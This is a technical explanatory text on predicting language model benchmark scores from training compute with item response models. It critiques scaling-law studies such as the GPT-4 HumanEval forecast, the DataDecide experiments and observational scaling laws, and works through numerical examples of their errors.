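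If compute determined ability exactly, with no unexplained part ε, the log-odds of success on item j would be a_jβ log C + a_j(α − b_j), which is a separate logistic regression on log C for each item, with its own slope and intercept. Any α and any positive β would fit equally well, because the difficulties and discriminations could compensate. Researchers could then drop ability and express each item's difficulty as an amount of compute. Ability becomes useful when models with equal compute differ, because a model that does unusually well on some items will probably do unusually well on others.

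For an unbuilt model, ε is unknown. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 10²⁴ model in the example could easily have an ability of 1.5 or 2.5, and so score 56% or 70%.

*Two-stage Estimation of Latent Variable Regression Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls one-stage maximum likelihood, which fits everything at once, the "gold standard". If the model is correct and the sample is large, its estimates are unbiased and as precise as possible. *Multilevel Item Response Models* (Adams, Wilson and Wu, 1997) recommended this kind of model to deal with the problems that arise when estimated abilities are used as regression outcomes. Kearns applies a related idea to language models, using model size to help estimate their abilities while still allowing for measurement error in the scores.

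The drawback is that a wrong line can distort the item estimates. If ability levels off at high compute but the model assumes a straight line, the largest models will score lower than the line predicts, and the fit can partly compensate by making the hard items harder. Kuha and Bakk (2023), in *Two-step estimation of latent trait models*, call the general problem interpretational confounding, meaning that the regression helps to define the quantity it is supposed to explain. They think it is less serious for continuous abilities than for models that sort people into classes. It is still a good reason to estimate abilities separately from the line at least once and plot them against log C, where a bend would be visible.

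As a compromise, Kuha and Bakk recommend estimating the item parameters without the regression, then holding them fixed while fitting the regression directly to the answers instead of to ability scores. This keeps compute from influencing the item parameters and avoids the errors that come from treating an estimated ability as the true one.

One such error is shrinkage. Many programs use a normal prior when they estimate abilities, which pulls each estimate towards the mean. If the abilities of the three existing models are estimated as −0.9, 0 and 0.9 instead of −1, 0 and 1, the line predicts 1.8 for the fourth model, and the forecast is 61% again. With a standard normal prior, this much shrinkage occurs when each model has answered about 36 right-or-wrong items of discrimination 1 whose difficulty equals its ability. With thousands of items, the shrinkage almost disappears.

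### How errors reach the forecast

For small errors, written δ, the slope formula also shows how a mistake in each coefficient changes the predicted score:

δS ≈ (1/N) Σ a_j p_j (1 − p_j) (δα + δβ log C − δb_j)

In the example at 10²⁴ FLOP, an error of 0.1 in ability changes the forecast by 1.4 points. Errors in α and β have to be considered together, because α is the predicted ability at 1 FLOP, far less compute than any real model uses. If β is too high by 0.05 and α is too low by 1.1, each error looks serious, but they cancel exactly at 10²² FLOP and leave ability only 0.1 too high at 10²⁴ FLOP.

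Extrapolating further makes the line less certain. If n models scatter around the line with standard deviation s, and m is their average log C, the standard error of the line at compute C is

s × √(1/n + (log C − m)²/Σ(log C_i − m)²)

With three models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP and s = 0.1, the standard error is 0.15 at 10²⁴ and 0.29 at 10²⁶. These correspond to 2.1 and 2.5 points on the benchmark score. The second figure is only slightly larger because the benchmark curve has flattened by then. Both figures assume that s is known. If the developer has to estimate it from the same three points, a conventional 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction instead of about 2. The planned model's own ε adds further uncertainty.

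Errors in estimated difficulty matter most when they all go in the same direction. Suppose 200 of 1,000 items have a true difficulty of 4, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors mostly average out, leaving a random error of about 0.15 points in the forecast. If the true difficulty of all 200 is 3 and calibration estimates it as 4, the forecast is 3 points too low. Such shared errors are likely for unsolved items, whose estimated difficulties depend heavily on the prior.

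Even symmetrical uncertainty about an item's difficulty can shift a forecast, because the item curve isn't straight. A model of ability 2 has a 12% chance of success on an item of difficulty 4. If the difficulty is equally likely to be 3 or 5, the average chance is 16%. A forecaster who uses only the best estimate of each difficulty will therefore tend to predict too low a score on a benchmark made up mostly of very hard items.

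### Why two-stage fitting understates the error

When researchers fit the line relating ability to compute in a separate stage, standard regression software calculates the line's uncertainty from how far the ability estimates scatter around it. But those estimates all depend on the same item parameters. An error in those parameters shifts all the abilities in a regular pattern, which adds little scatter, so the calculated uncertainty mostly leaves that error out.

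The five-item example shows how an error in one item difficulty can make a forecast much less accurate than its reported standard error suggests. Suppose the benchmark has thousands of items, divided equally among the five difficulties, so that chance is negligible. The hardest group has a true difficulty of 3, but calibration has put it at 4. The existing models do slightly better on that group than the fitted curves predict, so their estimated abilities are about −0.98, 0.04 and 1.09 instead of −1, 0 and 1. These points lie almost perfectly on a line. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the line gives an ability of 2.12, with a reported standard error of 0.02. The true value is 2, so the actual error is six times the reported standard error.

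In this case, the overestimated ability partly offsets the overestimated difficulty, so the forecast is 65%, compared with a true expected score of 67%. A forecaster who treats the two errors as independent will get the uncertainty wrong.

For their compromise method, Kuha and Bakk split the variance of the regression coefficients into the part that would remain if the item parameters were known and the part that comes from estimating them. They warn that leaving out the second part can seriously understate the total. Their formula also implies that adding models to the regression doesn't reduce the second part unless those models also improve the calibration. Testing ten more small models on badly calibrated items would make the regression line look more certain without improving the item parameter estimates.

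Noise in the individual ability estimates has the opposite effect. In *Correction for Item Response Theory Latent Trait Measurement Error*, Wang, Xu and Zhang (2019) simulated 200 or 2,000 students who took a 25-item test on four occasions, then fitted growth lines to their estimated abilities. Treating the estimates as exact overstated the variance around the lines by 79% to 94%, because it counted measurement error as real variation. It overstated the rate of growth by only 5% to 11%. The standard errors were also larger than those from two methods that corrected for measurement error.

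Wang and colleagues gave all their methods the true item parameters, so their simulation could not show the understatement that comes from calibration. The balance in their student tests is probably reversed for language models, because each model answers thousands of questions but few models are available to calibrate those questions.

A forecaster can include the calibration error without fitting everything at once. Kuha and Bakk describe a method by Levy that draws many plausible sets of item parameters and refits the regression for each. Computing the benchmark score from each set and its regression line then gives a range of forecasts that reflects how errors in ability and difficulty cancel or add up.

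Errors in the compute figures are a separate problem, because noise in a predictor flattens the regression line. Developers know how much compute their own models used, but outsiders often have to estimate it. In one simulation by Liu and colleagues, where the predictor was a score from five noisy indicators, uncorrected slopes came out 14% to 20% too low. Compute estimates are usually less noisy than that. If the true values of log C have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the slope will be about 8% too low.

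### What a straight line in log compute assumes

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success on a given item by the same factor, e^(aβ), however capable the model already is. It also means that ability has no ceiling, so the error rate on every item with positive discrimination falls towards zero as compute grows, whereas the scaling law for loss has a floor, E, that more compute cannot lower.

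Item response theory describes how answers depend on ability and has no variable for compute, so it does not guarantee the straight lines that Truong and colleagues found. They observed those lines in the models they tested.

The ability scale is also partly a matter of choice. A straight line stays straight only if the scale is shifted or stretched evenly. Rasch's original proficiency scale, ξ = e^θ, stretches θ unevenly but leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. In the worked example, the three existing models have θ = −1, 0 and 1, which is a straight line in log C, but ξ = 0.37, 1 and 2.72, which is a curve. Extending a straight line through the last two values of ξ gives 4.44 for the next model, which corresponds to θ = 1.49 and a score of 56%, 8 points below the original forecast.

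Wilson and De Boeck contrast models that specify the shape of the item curve with nonparametric models, which assume only that success becomes more likely as ability rises. Nonparametric models can rank test takers but can't measure the distances between them, because those distances come from the choice of curve. With only a ranking, any always-rising relation between ability and compute could be redrawn as a straight line, so asking whether it is straight would be meaningless.

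A poor choice of curve can therefore make a steady trend in ability look bent. Suppose the success rate on an item follows the cumulative normal curve, and each tenfold increase in compute moves a model one unit along it. Five successive models might have success rates of 16%, 50%, 84%, 97.7% and 99.87%. A researcher who assumes a logistic curve would convert these rates to log-odds of −1.67, 0, 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61. Ability then seems to grow faster after the third model, although it grows steadily on the normal scale. Extending the logistic line from the first three models would predict an error rate of 0.67% for the fifth, about five times the true rate.

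Comparing easy and hard items can help identify the cause. If ability itself levels off, success rates should start rising more slowly at the same compute on all items. If the assumed curve is wrong, the bend should appear at a similar success rate on each item, which easy items reach at lower compute than hard ones. This comparison covers only the compute range of existing models, so it can't rule out a bend between the largest of them and the planned model.

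## How well do item-level forecasts work in controlled experiments?

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions, before GPT-4 had finished training. To make these predictions, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty groups based on how well smaller models did on them. The smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

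OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was very accurate on the third-easiest group of problems and almost as accurate on most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI gives no reason for this. Strong models may still occasionally get easy problems wrong, which OpenAI's formula does not allow for.

The formula is a power law in the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

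−average of log(pass rate) = A × C^(−k)

The average is over the problems in a group, and A and k are positive constants. For a single problem, this is the Gompertz curve mentioned earlier, not the logistic curve of item response models, and the two can give very different forecasts. Suppose one model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a model with ten times the compute solves it in 10%. After another tenfold increase, OpenAI's formula predicts 32% and the logistic curve predicts 55%. The GPT-4 forecast is good evidence for grouping problems by difficulty, but it provides little evidence for or against the logistic curve.

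The formula is also undefined if a model never solves a problem, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI limited the fit to problems that every small model solved at least once, given enough attempts. That left out the hardest problems, where a much stronger model has the most room to improve.

Two HumanEval problems in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) illustrate why grouping helps. As models grew from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate rose from 36% to 80% on the easier problem and from 0.06% to 0.8% on the harder one. The average rose by 22 percentage points, nearly all from the easier problem, even though the harder problem's pass rate grew 13-fold. Once models have mastered the easier problem, all further gains must come from the harder one. Measuring pass rates as low as 0.06% takes many attempts. The reported rates are all multiples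 of 1/1,600, so 0.06% probably means one success in 1,600 attempts.

### The DataDecide experiment

Truong and colleagues ran a much larger test in their 2026 scaling study, using models from *DataDecide*. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) had trained these models to study whether small models can show which training data will produce the best large model. They prepared 25 data recipes from public text collections, varying the sources, the filtering and the removal of duplicates. On each recipe they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, always with about 100 tokens per parameter. Training compute ranged from roughly 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Apart from the data, models of the same size had the same design, so comparisons between them are much cleaner than comparisons between published models from different companies.

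Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints from these models and 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They calibrated the questions on the answers of models from five randomly chosen recipes, roughly 1,300 checkpoints. For each of the other 20 recipes, they estimated the models' abilities from only 50 questions per benchmark, each chosen to be as informative as possible. They then fitted a straight line of ability against log C for each recipe and extended it to the 1-billion-parameter size. They repeated the procedure with five random splits of the recipes and averaged the results.

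The reported 99.9% reduction in questions comes from comparing 50 questions with the total for all ten benchmarks. Using 50 questions on each benchmark means 500 in all, a reduction of 98.7%. The experiment also needed answers to every question for the five calibration recipes, so it used about a fifth of the full set of answers overall. The larger reduction applies only to a developer who reuses the calibration for many later models.

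### Decision accuracy

Each forecast was a prediction of which of two recipes would give the higher benchmark accuracy at 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the forecast was correct. Twenty recipes make 190 pairs, and random guessing would get half of them right.

Decision accuracy can differ a lot from accuracy in predicting scores. Suppose three recipes will score 40%, 42% and 45%. Forecasts of 50%, 52% and 55% are ten points too high, but they rank every pair correctly and so have perfect decision accuracy. Forecasts of 41%, 40% and 45% are never off by more than two points, but they rank one of the three pairs in the wrong order.

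Even a perfect method would sometimes be scored as wrong because results vary randomly between training runs. Magnusson and colleagues trained each 1-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds and defined the winner by average accuracy across the three runs. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points. With that much noise, a recipe that is truly worse by 1 point would still win about 27% of the time.

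### The two-step comparator

Truong and colleagues compared their forecasts with the two-step method of Bhagia and colleagues, in a version that uses compute alone:

L = E + A/C^p

accuracy = floor + rise × σ(k(L₀ − L))

L is the loss on the text of the correct answers, measured per byte so that it does not depend on how a model splits words into tokens. In the S-shaped curve for accuracy, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness. A second version of the method predicts the average probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

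Truong and colleagues made four versions of the item response forecasts. They fitted the one- and two-parameter models once to right-or-wrong answers and once to probabilities. The versions fitted to probabilities are the Beta-IRT models described earlier.

Magnusson and colleagues had already tested eight variants of the comparator on their own models. The standard version's accuracy forecasts for the 1-billion-parameter models were off by 3.1 points on average. Two variants that predicted accuracy directly, without first predicting loss, were off by 17 and 42 points. A variant with separate terms for parameters and tokens did worst, at 65 points. The fit probably could not separate the two effects because the number of training tokens was always about 100 times the number of parameters.

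None of the eight variants gave better decisions for the same compute than a much simpler method, which is to train one small model on each recipe and assume that the winner will stay ahead at the larger size. With 150-million-parameter models, each using about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter one, this gets about 80% of pairs of recipes right. But it can never predict that one recipe will overtake another. Magnusson and colleagues saw many trend lines cross, though random variation accounts for some of the crossings.

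Truong and colleagues did not include this simple ranking among their six methods, so their results can show that item response forecasts beat other scaling laws, but not that they beat the ranking.

### Results by benchmark

The table below gives their results for Beta-IRT. For contrast, the last column gives the relative error when Bhagia and colleagues used the two-step method to predict the score of a single model with 6.9 billion parameters.

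| Benchmark | Beta-IRT's ranking of recipes | Two-step error for one larger model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | Tied for best | 16.9% |
| ARC Easy | Tied for best | 9.4% |
| MMLU | Tied for best | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | Best | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | Best | 10.6% |
| PIQA | Best | 1.0% |
| SocialIQA | Best | 2.0% |
| BoolQ | No trend | 1.8% |
| HellaSwag | No trend | 1.4% |
| WinoGrande | No trend | 8.9% |

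On the two ARC benchmarks and MMLU, Beta-IRT tied with the two-step method that uses probabilities, and both beat all the methods that use right-or-wrong answers. The gain therefore came from recording probabilities rather than from modeling individual questions. This agrees with the results of Magnusson and colleagues, who used small models to rank recipes. On two coding benchmarks that were too hard for small models, switching from accuracy to the probability of the correct answer raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. For models within a factor of ten of the target compute, however, accuracy tended to become the better guide.

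The better evidence for item response models comes from CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, where Beta-IRT beat the two-step method even when both used probabilities. The reason for its advantage is less clear. Beta-IRT gives more weight to informative questions, but it also fits a straight line with two parameters per recipe, while the two-step method fits curves with seven, which can easily follow the noise in a few small models. None of the six methods fitted a straight line to the log-odds of each benchmark's average probability, which would have separated the two explanations.

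The description of the experiment also doesn't make clear how many questions the two-step fits used. Beta-IRT matched or beat them with 50 questions per benchmark, which is a strong result if the two-step fits used every question. If they used a random 50, part of Beta-IRT's advantage may come from choosing better questions.

The rankings worked well on ARC Challenge even though it has the largest score error of the ten, so ease of ranking and ease of predicting a score evidently don't go together. BoolQ's score error was only 1.8%, partly by luck. Bhagia and colleagues missed its loss by 11.4%, and they missed its accuracy by 4.3% when they used the true loss, so the two errors must have partly cancelled.

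### Why three benchmarks showed no trend

Truong and colleagues attribute the failures on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande to questions that are too alike, which they regard as a property of the benchmarks and not a limitation of their method. The standard deviation of the questions' discriminations is 0.61 on ARC Challenge, 0.30 on HellaSwag and 0.14 on BoolQ. The difficulties of HellaSwag's questions also vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.29, about half that of ARC Challenge. Truong and colleagues also call BoolQ and HellaSwag extremely noisy, and say that neither their method nor the two-step method finds a reliable trend on them.

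This is convincing for BoolQ. Magnusson and colleagues could rank recipes on it little better than chance until they used partly trained models of the target size. Bhagia and colleagues found that accuracy across a small model's last ten checkpoints varied more on BoolQ than on any other benchmark.

HellaSwag, by contrast, had the steadiest loss of the ten in the same comparison by Bhagia and colleagues. Magnusson and colleagues also got more than 80% of pairs right on HellaSwag with only 0.01% of the target compute, by ranking small models on probabilities. Truong and colleagues used the same models. HellaSwag's questions therefore contain information about which recipe is better, but the item response forecasts did not capture it.

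A shortage of questions is one likely cause. With right-or-wrong scoring, 50 questions with a discrimination of 0.5 give a standard error of at least 0.57 in the estimate of a model's ability, while 5,000 such questions would reduce it to 0.06. Scoring with probabilities reduces the error, but weakly informative questions still require a larger sample. If the two-step method had access to all the questions and also failed, the shortage can't be the whole explanation. Extending a fitted curve to a larger model size magnifies small errors in its slope, a problem that comparing small models directly avoids.

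### From easy questions to hard ones

An item response model can also predict how a language model will do on questions it has never seen. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easy and a hard part by the average probability of the correct answer. They estimated each checkpoint's ability from only the easy part, then combined it with the item parameters of the hard part to predict a curve of performance against compute for the hard questions. The predicted curve lay close to the measured one in their example from OpenBookQA, and also when they estimated abilities on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and predicted results on the harder ARC Challenge.

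This kind of forecast could save a developer a lot of testing, but it is easier than forecasting a larger model. The five calibration recipes had already answered the hard questions, so the difficulty of those questions was known. Each checkpoint's ability estimate also came from its own answers, at the same level of compute. The test therefore covers forecasts from one set of questions to another, but not from small models to large ones.

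Truong and colleagues also cite as support a correlation of 0.99 between abilities on ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. Model size alone could produce this correlation, because the models differ enormously in size and larger models do better on both benchmarks. Suppose that size contributes a standard deviation of 1 to each ability, and that the recipe contributes a further 0.1. The correlation would be 0.99 even if the recipe's effect on one benchmark were unrelated to its effect on the other. The correlation among models of a single size would be much more informative for choosing between recipes.

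### Item difficulties matter little for rankings

Truong and colleagues use the same item parameters for every recipe on a given benchmark. As long as the discriminations are positive, a higher ability always means a higher predicted score, so the recipe with the highest predicted ability ranks first regardless of the item difficulties.

In the worked example, changing the hardest item's difficulty from 4 to 3 raised the forecast from 64% to 67%. With two recipes, the same change would raise both forecasts without changing their order. Inaccurate item parameters can still produce a wrong ranking by distorting the ability estimates, particularly when different models answer different questions. But decision accuracy barely tests the final conversion from ability to score, which a developer needs in order to predict whether a planned model will reach 60% or 70%.

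The same experiment could test it. The 20 recipes have measured accuracies at 1 billion parameters, so the average gap between predicted and actual scores would be easy to compute for the versions that predict accuracy. The versions that use probabilities would first need a way to convert them to accuracies.

### Calibrating with models as large as the target

The calibration set appears to include models as large as the target. Truong and colleagues divided the data by recipe, not by size, and do not mention leaving out the largest models of the five calibration recipes. If they kept those models, the difficulty estimate for every question already reflected how 1-billion-parameter models answer it, and the forecast extrapolated only ability.

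A developer planning the largest model yet has no such information and would have to guess the difficulty of the questions that every existing model fails. The experiment avoids this problem almost entirely. It also gives the item response forecasts an advantage over the two-step method, which uses data only from smaller models trained on the recipe being forecast.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs item difficulties calibrated on earlier models, which limits it to established benchmarks, while ordinary power laws can extend to unseen levels of compute. They also warn that the difficulties may not hold if the evaluation set-up changes.

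*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter method. It groups questions by how a series of small models performs on them, without using the target model's results. An equally strict version of the item response experiment would calibrate the questions on models of up to, say, 150 million parameters and then forecast the scores at 1 billion. The published models are sufficient for this.

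The target model is also small. It was trained with 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than half a percent of the compute used for the 6.9-billion-parameter model in the table. Ability could be linear in log C up to this scale but not at larger ones.

An earlier draft by Truong and colleagues included larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters, from six families. In one part, they took item difficulties from a separate set of 42 to 91 finished models and scored answers as right or wrong. Abilities estimated from 100 well-chosen questions were less noisy than accuracy on 100 random ones. But in the examples they show, both ability and accuracy jumped during training and were hard to predict. The probability of the correct answer rose more smoothly. In the one-parameter model, ability on a fixed set of questions depends only on the number of correct answers, so a jump in accuracy must also produce a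 jump in ability.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

Some developers let a model try a problem many times, for example when a program can check the answers automatically. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). The benchmark score is the average of this chance over all the problems. Item response models are well suited to this calculation because they estimate the chance of success in a single attempt for every problem.

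Truong and colleagues tested item-level forecasts with 12 models and 120 questions. The questions came from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from two versions of MMLU, and each model answered each question up to 2,500 times. They calibrated the questions on eight randomly chosen models and tested the forecasts on the other four, allowing only 50 attempts per question. Over 100 random splits, the item response forecasts of pass@k were more accurate than the standard method's for nearly every combination of model and benchmark.

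The standard method here uses the success rate from the 50 attempts as p in the formula. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all 50 attempts. The method then estimates p as zero and predicts that the model will still fail after 500 attempts, when the true chance of at least one success is over 99%. An item response model avoids this by using other models' answers to the same question. Any sensible prior on p would also help, so this comparator is fairly easy to beat.

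Truong and colleagues also removed questions with extremely low success rates, where forecasts for many attempts are most sensitive to small errors in the estimated success rate. With 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.1% gives a pass@k of 63%, but a rate of 0.01% gives only 10%.

Eight models are very few for calibration, so Truong and colleagues rely mainly on the one-parameter model. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang et al., 2026) studies when such small sets of models risk distorting the conclusions drawn from a benchmark. The 12 models are also closely related, since nine appear from their names to derive from the Qwen family. Truong and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Each tested model answered the questions itself, so none of these forecasts was for a model that had not yet been trained.

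In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) made forecasts without using the target models' answers. Their main model predicts a few underlying skills from a model's size and number of training tokens. For this experiment, they used ten models from the Llama 3 Instruct, Gemma and Pythia families and held out the largest in each family. The questions were an earlier study's sample from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each question, they fitted a logistic regression to the other seven models' results to predict the chance of a correct answer from a model's skills. This is an item response model with several abilities instead of one. They then predicted the held-out models' skills from size and tokens, converted those skills into a success rate for each question, and put the rates into the formula for pass@k.

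Maia Polo and colleagues report that the predicted curves were accurate for all three models. Unlike the DataDecide rankings, this tests the predicted level of performance, and neither the skills nor the question curves depended on results from the held-out models. The result is encouraging, but three models are a small sample. The curves for single questions are also likely to be unreliable, because with three skills, as in the version they interpret in detail, each question has four coefficients to estimate from seven models. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average over many questions, so the benchmark forecast can be good even if the forecasts for individual questions are poor.

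The extrapolation was also fairly short. In the Llama 3 family, the held-out model had 70 billion parameters, about nine times as many as the smaller model's 8 billion.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that longer extrapolations can be much less stable. It fitted scaling laws to whole-benchmark pass rates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to predict the pass rate of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters and was trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The fitted parameters changed considerably as larger models were added, and settled only once the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated across a factor of at least 1,000 in compute, but it covered problems that the small models could already sometimes solve.

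## What can be predicted when whole benchmarks replace single questions?

Published benchmark scores are much easier to find than models' answers to single questions. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used such scores to build a benchmark-level relative of the item response model, which they call an observational scaling law. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 published base models from 21 families, and used them to predict results on other tasks without training any models of their own. Base models are trained only to predict text, with no further training to follow instructions.

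### The three equations

In the notation used so far, the law has three parts:

B_ik ≈ m_k + λ_k · θ_i

θ_i ≈ α_f + β_f log C_i

Y_i ≈ σ(w · θ_i + c)

Here θ_i is a list of three abilities for model i, and a dot between two lists means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In the first equation, B_ik is the model's score on standard benchmark k, m_k is the average score on that benchmark, and λ_k lists the loadings, which are the weights of the abilities in that score. The second equation is the compute link, with a separate intercept and slope for each ability in each family f. The third uses the abilities to calculate Y_i, the model's accuracy on the target task.

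The third equation is the two-parameter item curve, with discrimination w and difficulty −c/w, when there is only one ability. With three abilities, a task no longer has a single difficulty, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Kearns explains that the law keeps the logistic form of earlier benchmark forecasts but replaces scale with abilities.

The family appears only in the second equation. Ruan and colleagues assume that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but that two models with the same abilities do equally well on the target task, whatever their family. This lets them fit one curve to models from many developers, including models such as GPT-4, whose compute is secret.

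The first equation is a straight line and the third is an S-curve, so the law uses a different curve for a benchmark depending on whether it is a predictor or the target. The straight line makes abilities easy to compute, since each is a weighted sum of scores. But it also lets guessing floors and 100% ceilings carry over into the abilities, which item response models are designed to prevent.

### Abilities as principal components

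Ruan and colleagues estimate the abilities with principal component analysis. With two benchmarks, each model is a point on a chart, with one score on each axis. If good models tend to do well on both, the points form a long, thin cloud, and a model's position along its length captures most of the variation in the two scores. That direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. The method works the same way with eight benchmarks, where each model is a point in eight dimensions.

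The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three together for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues report these loadings:

| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| HellaSwag | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| WinoGrande | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |
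| GSM8K | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| XWinograd | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

A model that scores ten points above average on every benchmark gets 0.26 on the first component and close to 0 on the other two. Ruan and colleagues call the first component general capability, the second reasoning and the third programming. A model can raise its score on the second by doing better at mathematics and code, but also by doing worse at HellaSwag, which tests commonsense completion of short passages. Other studies count the abilities differently, and some critics think the first component mostly reflects model size.

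Ruan and colleagues subtract each benchmark's average but don't put the benchmarks on a common scale, so benchmarks whose scores vary more count for more. This is probably one reason GSM8K has a loading of 0.55 on the first component and TruthfulQA only 0.08.

The loadings also depend on which models are in the sample. Ruan and colleagues recompute the components from the weaker models alone before each forecast, so that the stronger models being predicted don't influence it. Most of the weaker models score near the guessing rate of 25% on MMLU, so their MMLU scores differ little. In the resulting formula for a word-unscrambling task, HellaSwag has a coefficient of 5.73 and MMLU only 1.02.

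### How well compute predicts the components

Within a model family, the first component rises almost linearly with log compute. Ruan and colleagues plot 12 families, and a straight line explains at least 94% of the variance in each (R² ≥ 0.94). R² is 1.00 for Llama 2, but that line is fitted to only three models.

Ten times the compute adds 0.13 to the first component for OPT, an early open family from Meta, and 0.52 for Llama 2. Ruan and colleagues interpret these slopes as each family's compute efficiency. Part of the difference is probably a floor effect. Every OPT model scores between 24% and 27% on MMLU, so MMLU adds almost nothing to OPT's slope despite having one of the largest loadings. A larger OPT model might well have improved faster than the line predicts.

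The other two components follow compute less reliably. For Qwen1.5, a family of seven models, R² is 0.08 for the second component and 0.04 for the third, and for Falcon both are about zero. As compute grows, the second component rises in some families and falls in others. This makes sense if weak models gain mostly on HellaSwag and stronger ones mostly on mathematics, but it means a family's trend could reverse as its models get larger.

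### Fitting the target task

Less than 1% of the scores in the table are missing. The program fills each gap with the benchmark's average, finds the first component, replaces the filled values with the ones the component implies, and repeats the last two steps until the values settle. It then extracts three components and fits the target curve by least squares. The curve is allowed a small floor, but the best floor is zero in most fits.

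The result is a log-odds for each model, P = w · θ + c, which has no natural unit. Ruan and colleagues make it easier to read by converting it into compute. They take the Llama 2 models, fit a line P = u log C + v, and solve it for C:

log C_eq = (P − v)/u

This gives the model's Llama-2-equivalent compute, which is how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it on the target task.

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Putting its benchmark scores into the published formula for two-digit multiplication gives P = 0.94, or a predicted accuracy of 72%. The Llama 2 line for that task, P = 2.22 log(C/10²¹) − 4.45, reaches the same P at 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. This is Phi-2's equivalent compute, and it is about 12 times what Microsoft used. On GSM8K, when the model writes out its reasoning, the same calculation gives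 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Equivalent compute therefore depends on the task and can't serve as a general measure of a model's efficiency.

The conversion only relabels the horizontal axis. Each model's position in Llama-2-equivalent FLOP still comes from its benchmark scores, so a chart that uses this axis is not a forecast from compute.

### Tests on larger models

In their main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the results of the other 30. Four of the tasks came from an earlier list of "emergent" abilities, on which small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. A steep S-curve can look like a jump when only a few models are plotted, and plotting dozens shows the scores in between.

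Many of the 47 models already scored close to perfect on the two arithmetic tasks, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the predictors.

They also tested chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They tested self-consistency too, where the model does this five times and the most common answer is scored. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, converted from the published squared errors. The last column adds models released later.

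| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from three components | Three components, later models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 | 10 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 7 | 8 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19 | 7 | 8 |

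Forecasts from the components are more accurate than forecasts from compute on every task, but the comparison favors the components. The compute forecast uses a single curve for all families, although the overall method starts from the observation that families differ in efficiency. The component forecast also has much more information, because it uses each larger model's own scores on up to eight benchmarks.

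The chain-of-thought curves predict that the technique helps more as training compute increases. On the Llama 2 scale, a model at 10²³ FLOP should get 7% of GSM8K right with direct answers and 19% with chain of thought. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a model should get 18% and 64%. A researcher who tested chain of thought only on small models would badly underestimate how much it helps larger ones. Self-consistency adds much less, about 11 points at 10²⁴ FLOP over a single sampled chain of thought.

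Some of the fitted formulas are hard to believe, even where the forecasts are fairly good. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the largest coefficient, 34.27, is for XWinograd, which tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to in several languages. Three more percentage points on XWinograd would raise a model's predicted subtraction accuracy from 50% to 74%. There is no obvious reason why pronouns should matter that much for subtraction, so the coefficient probably reflects a coincidence among the weaker models.

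The subtraction forecast is also very sensitive to the number of components. With one or two, the typical error is 60 points, far worse than the compute forecast. On word unscrambling, one component also does worse than compute, and four do much worse than three. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because it gave the best results in most of their experiments, so the errors on the original 30 models are not a completely independent check of that choice.

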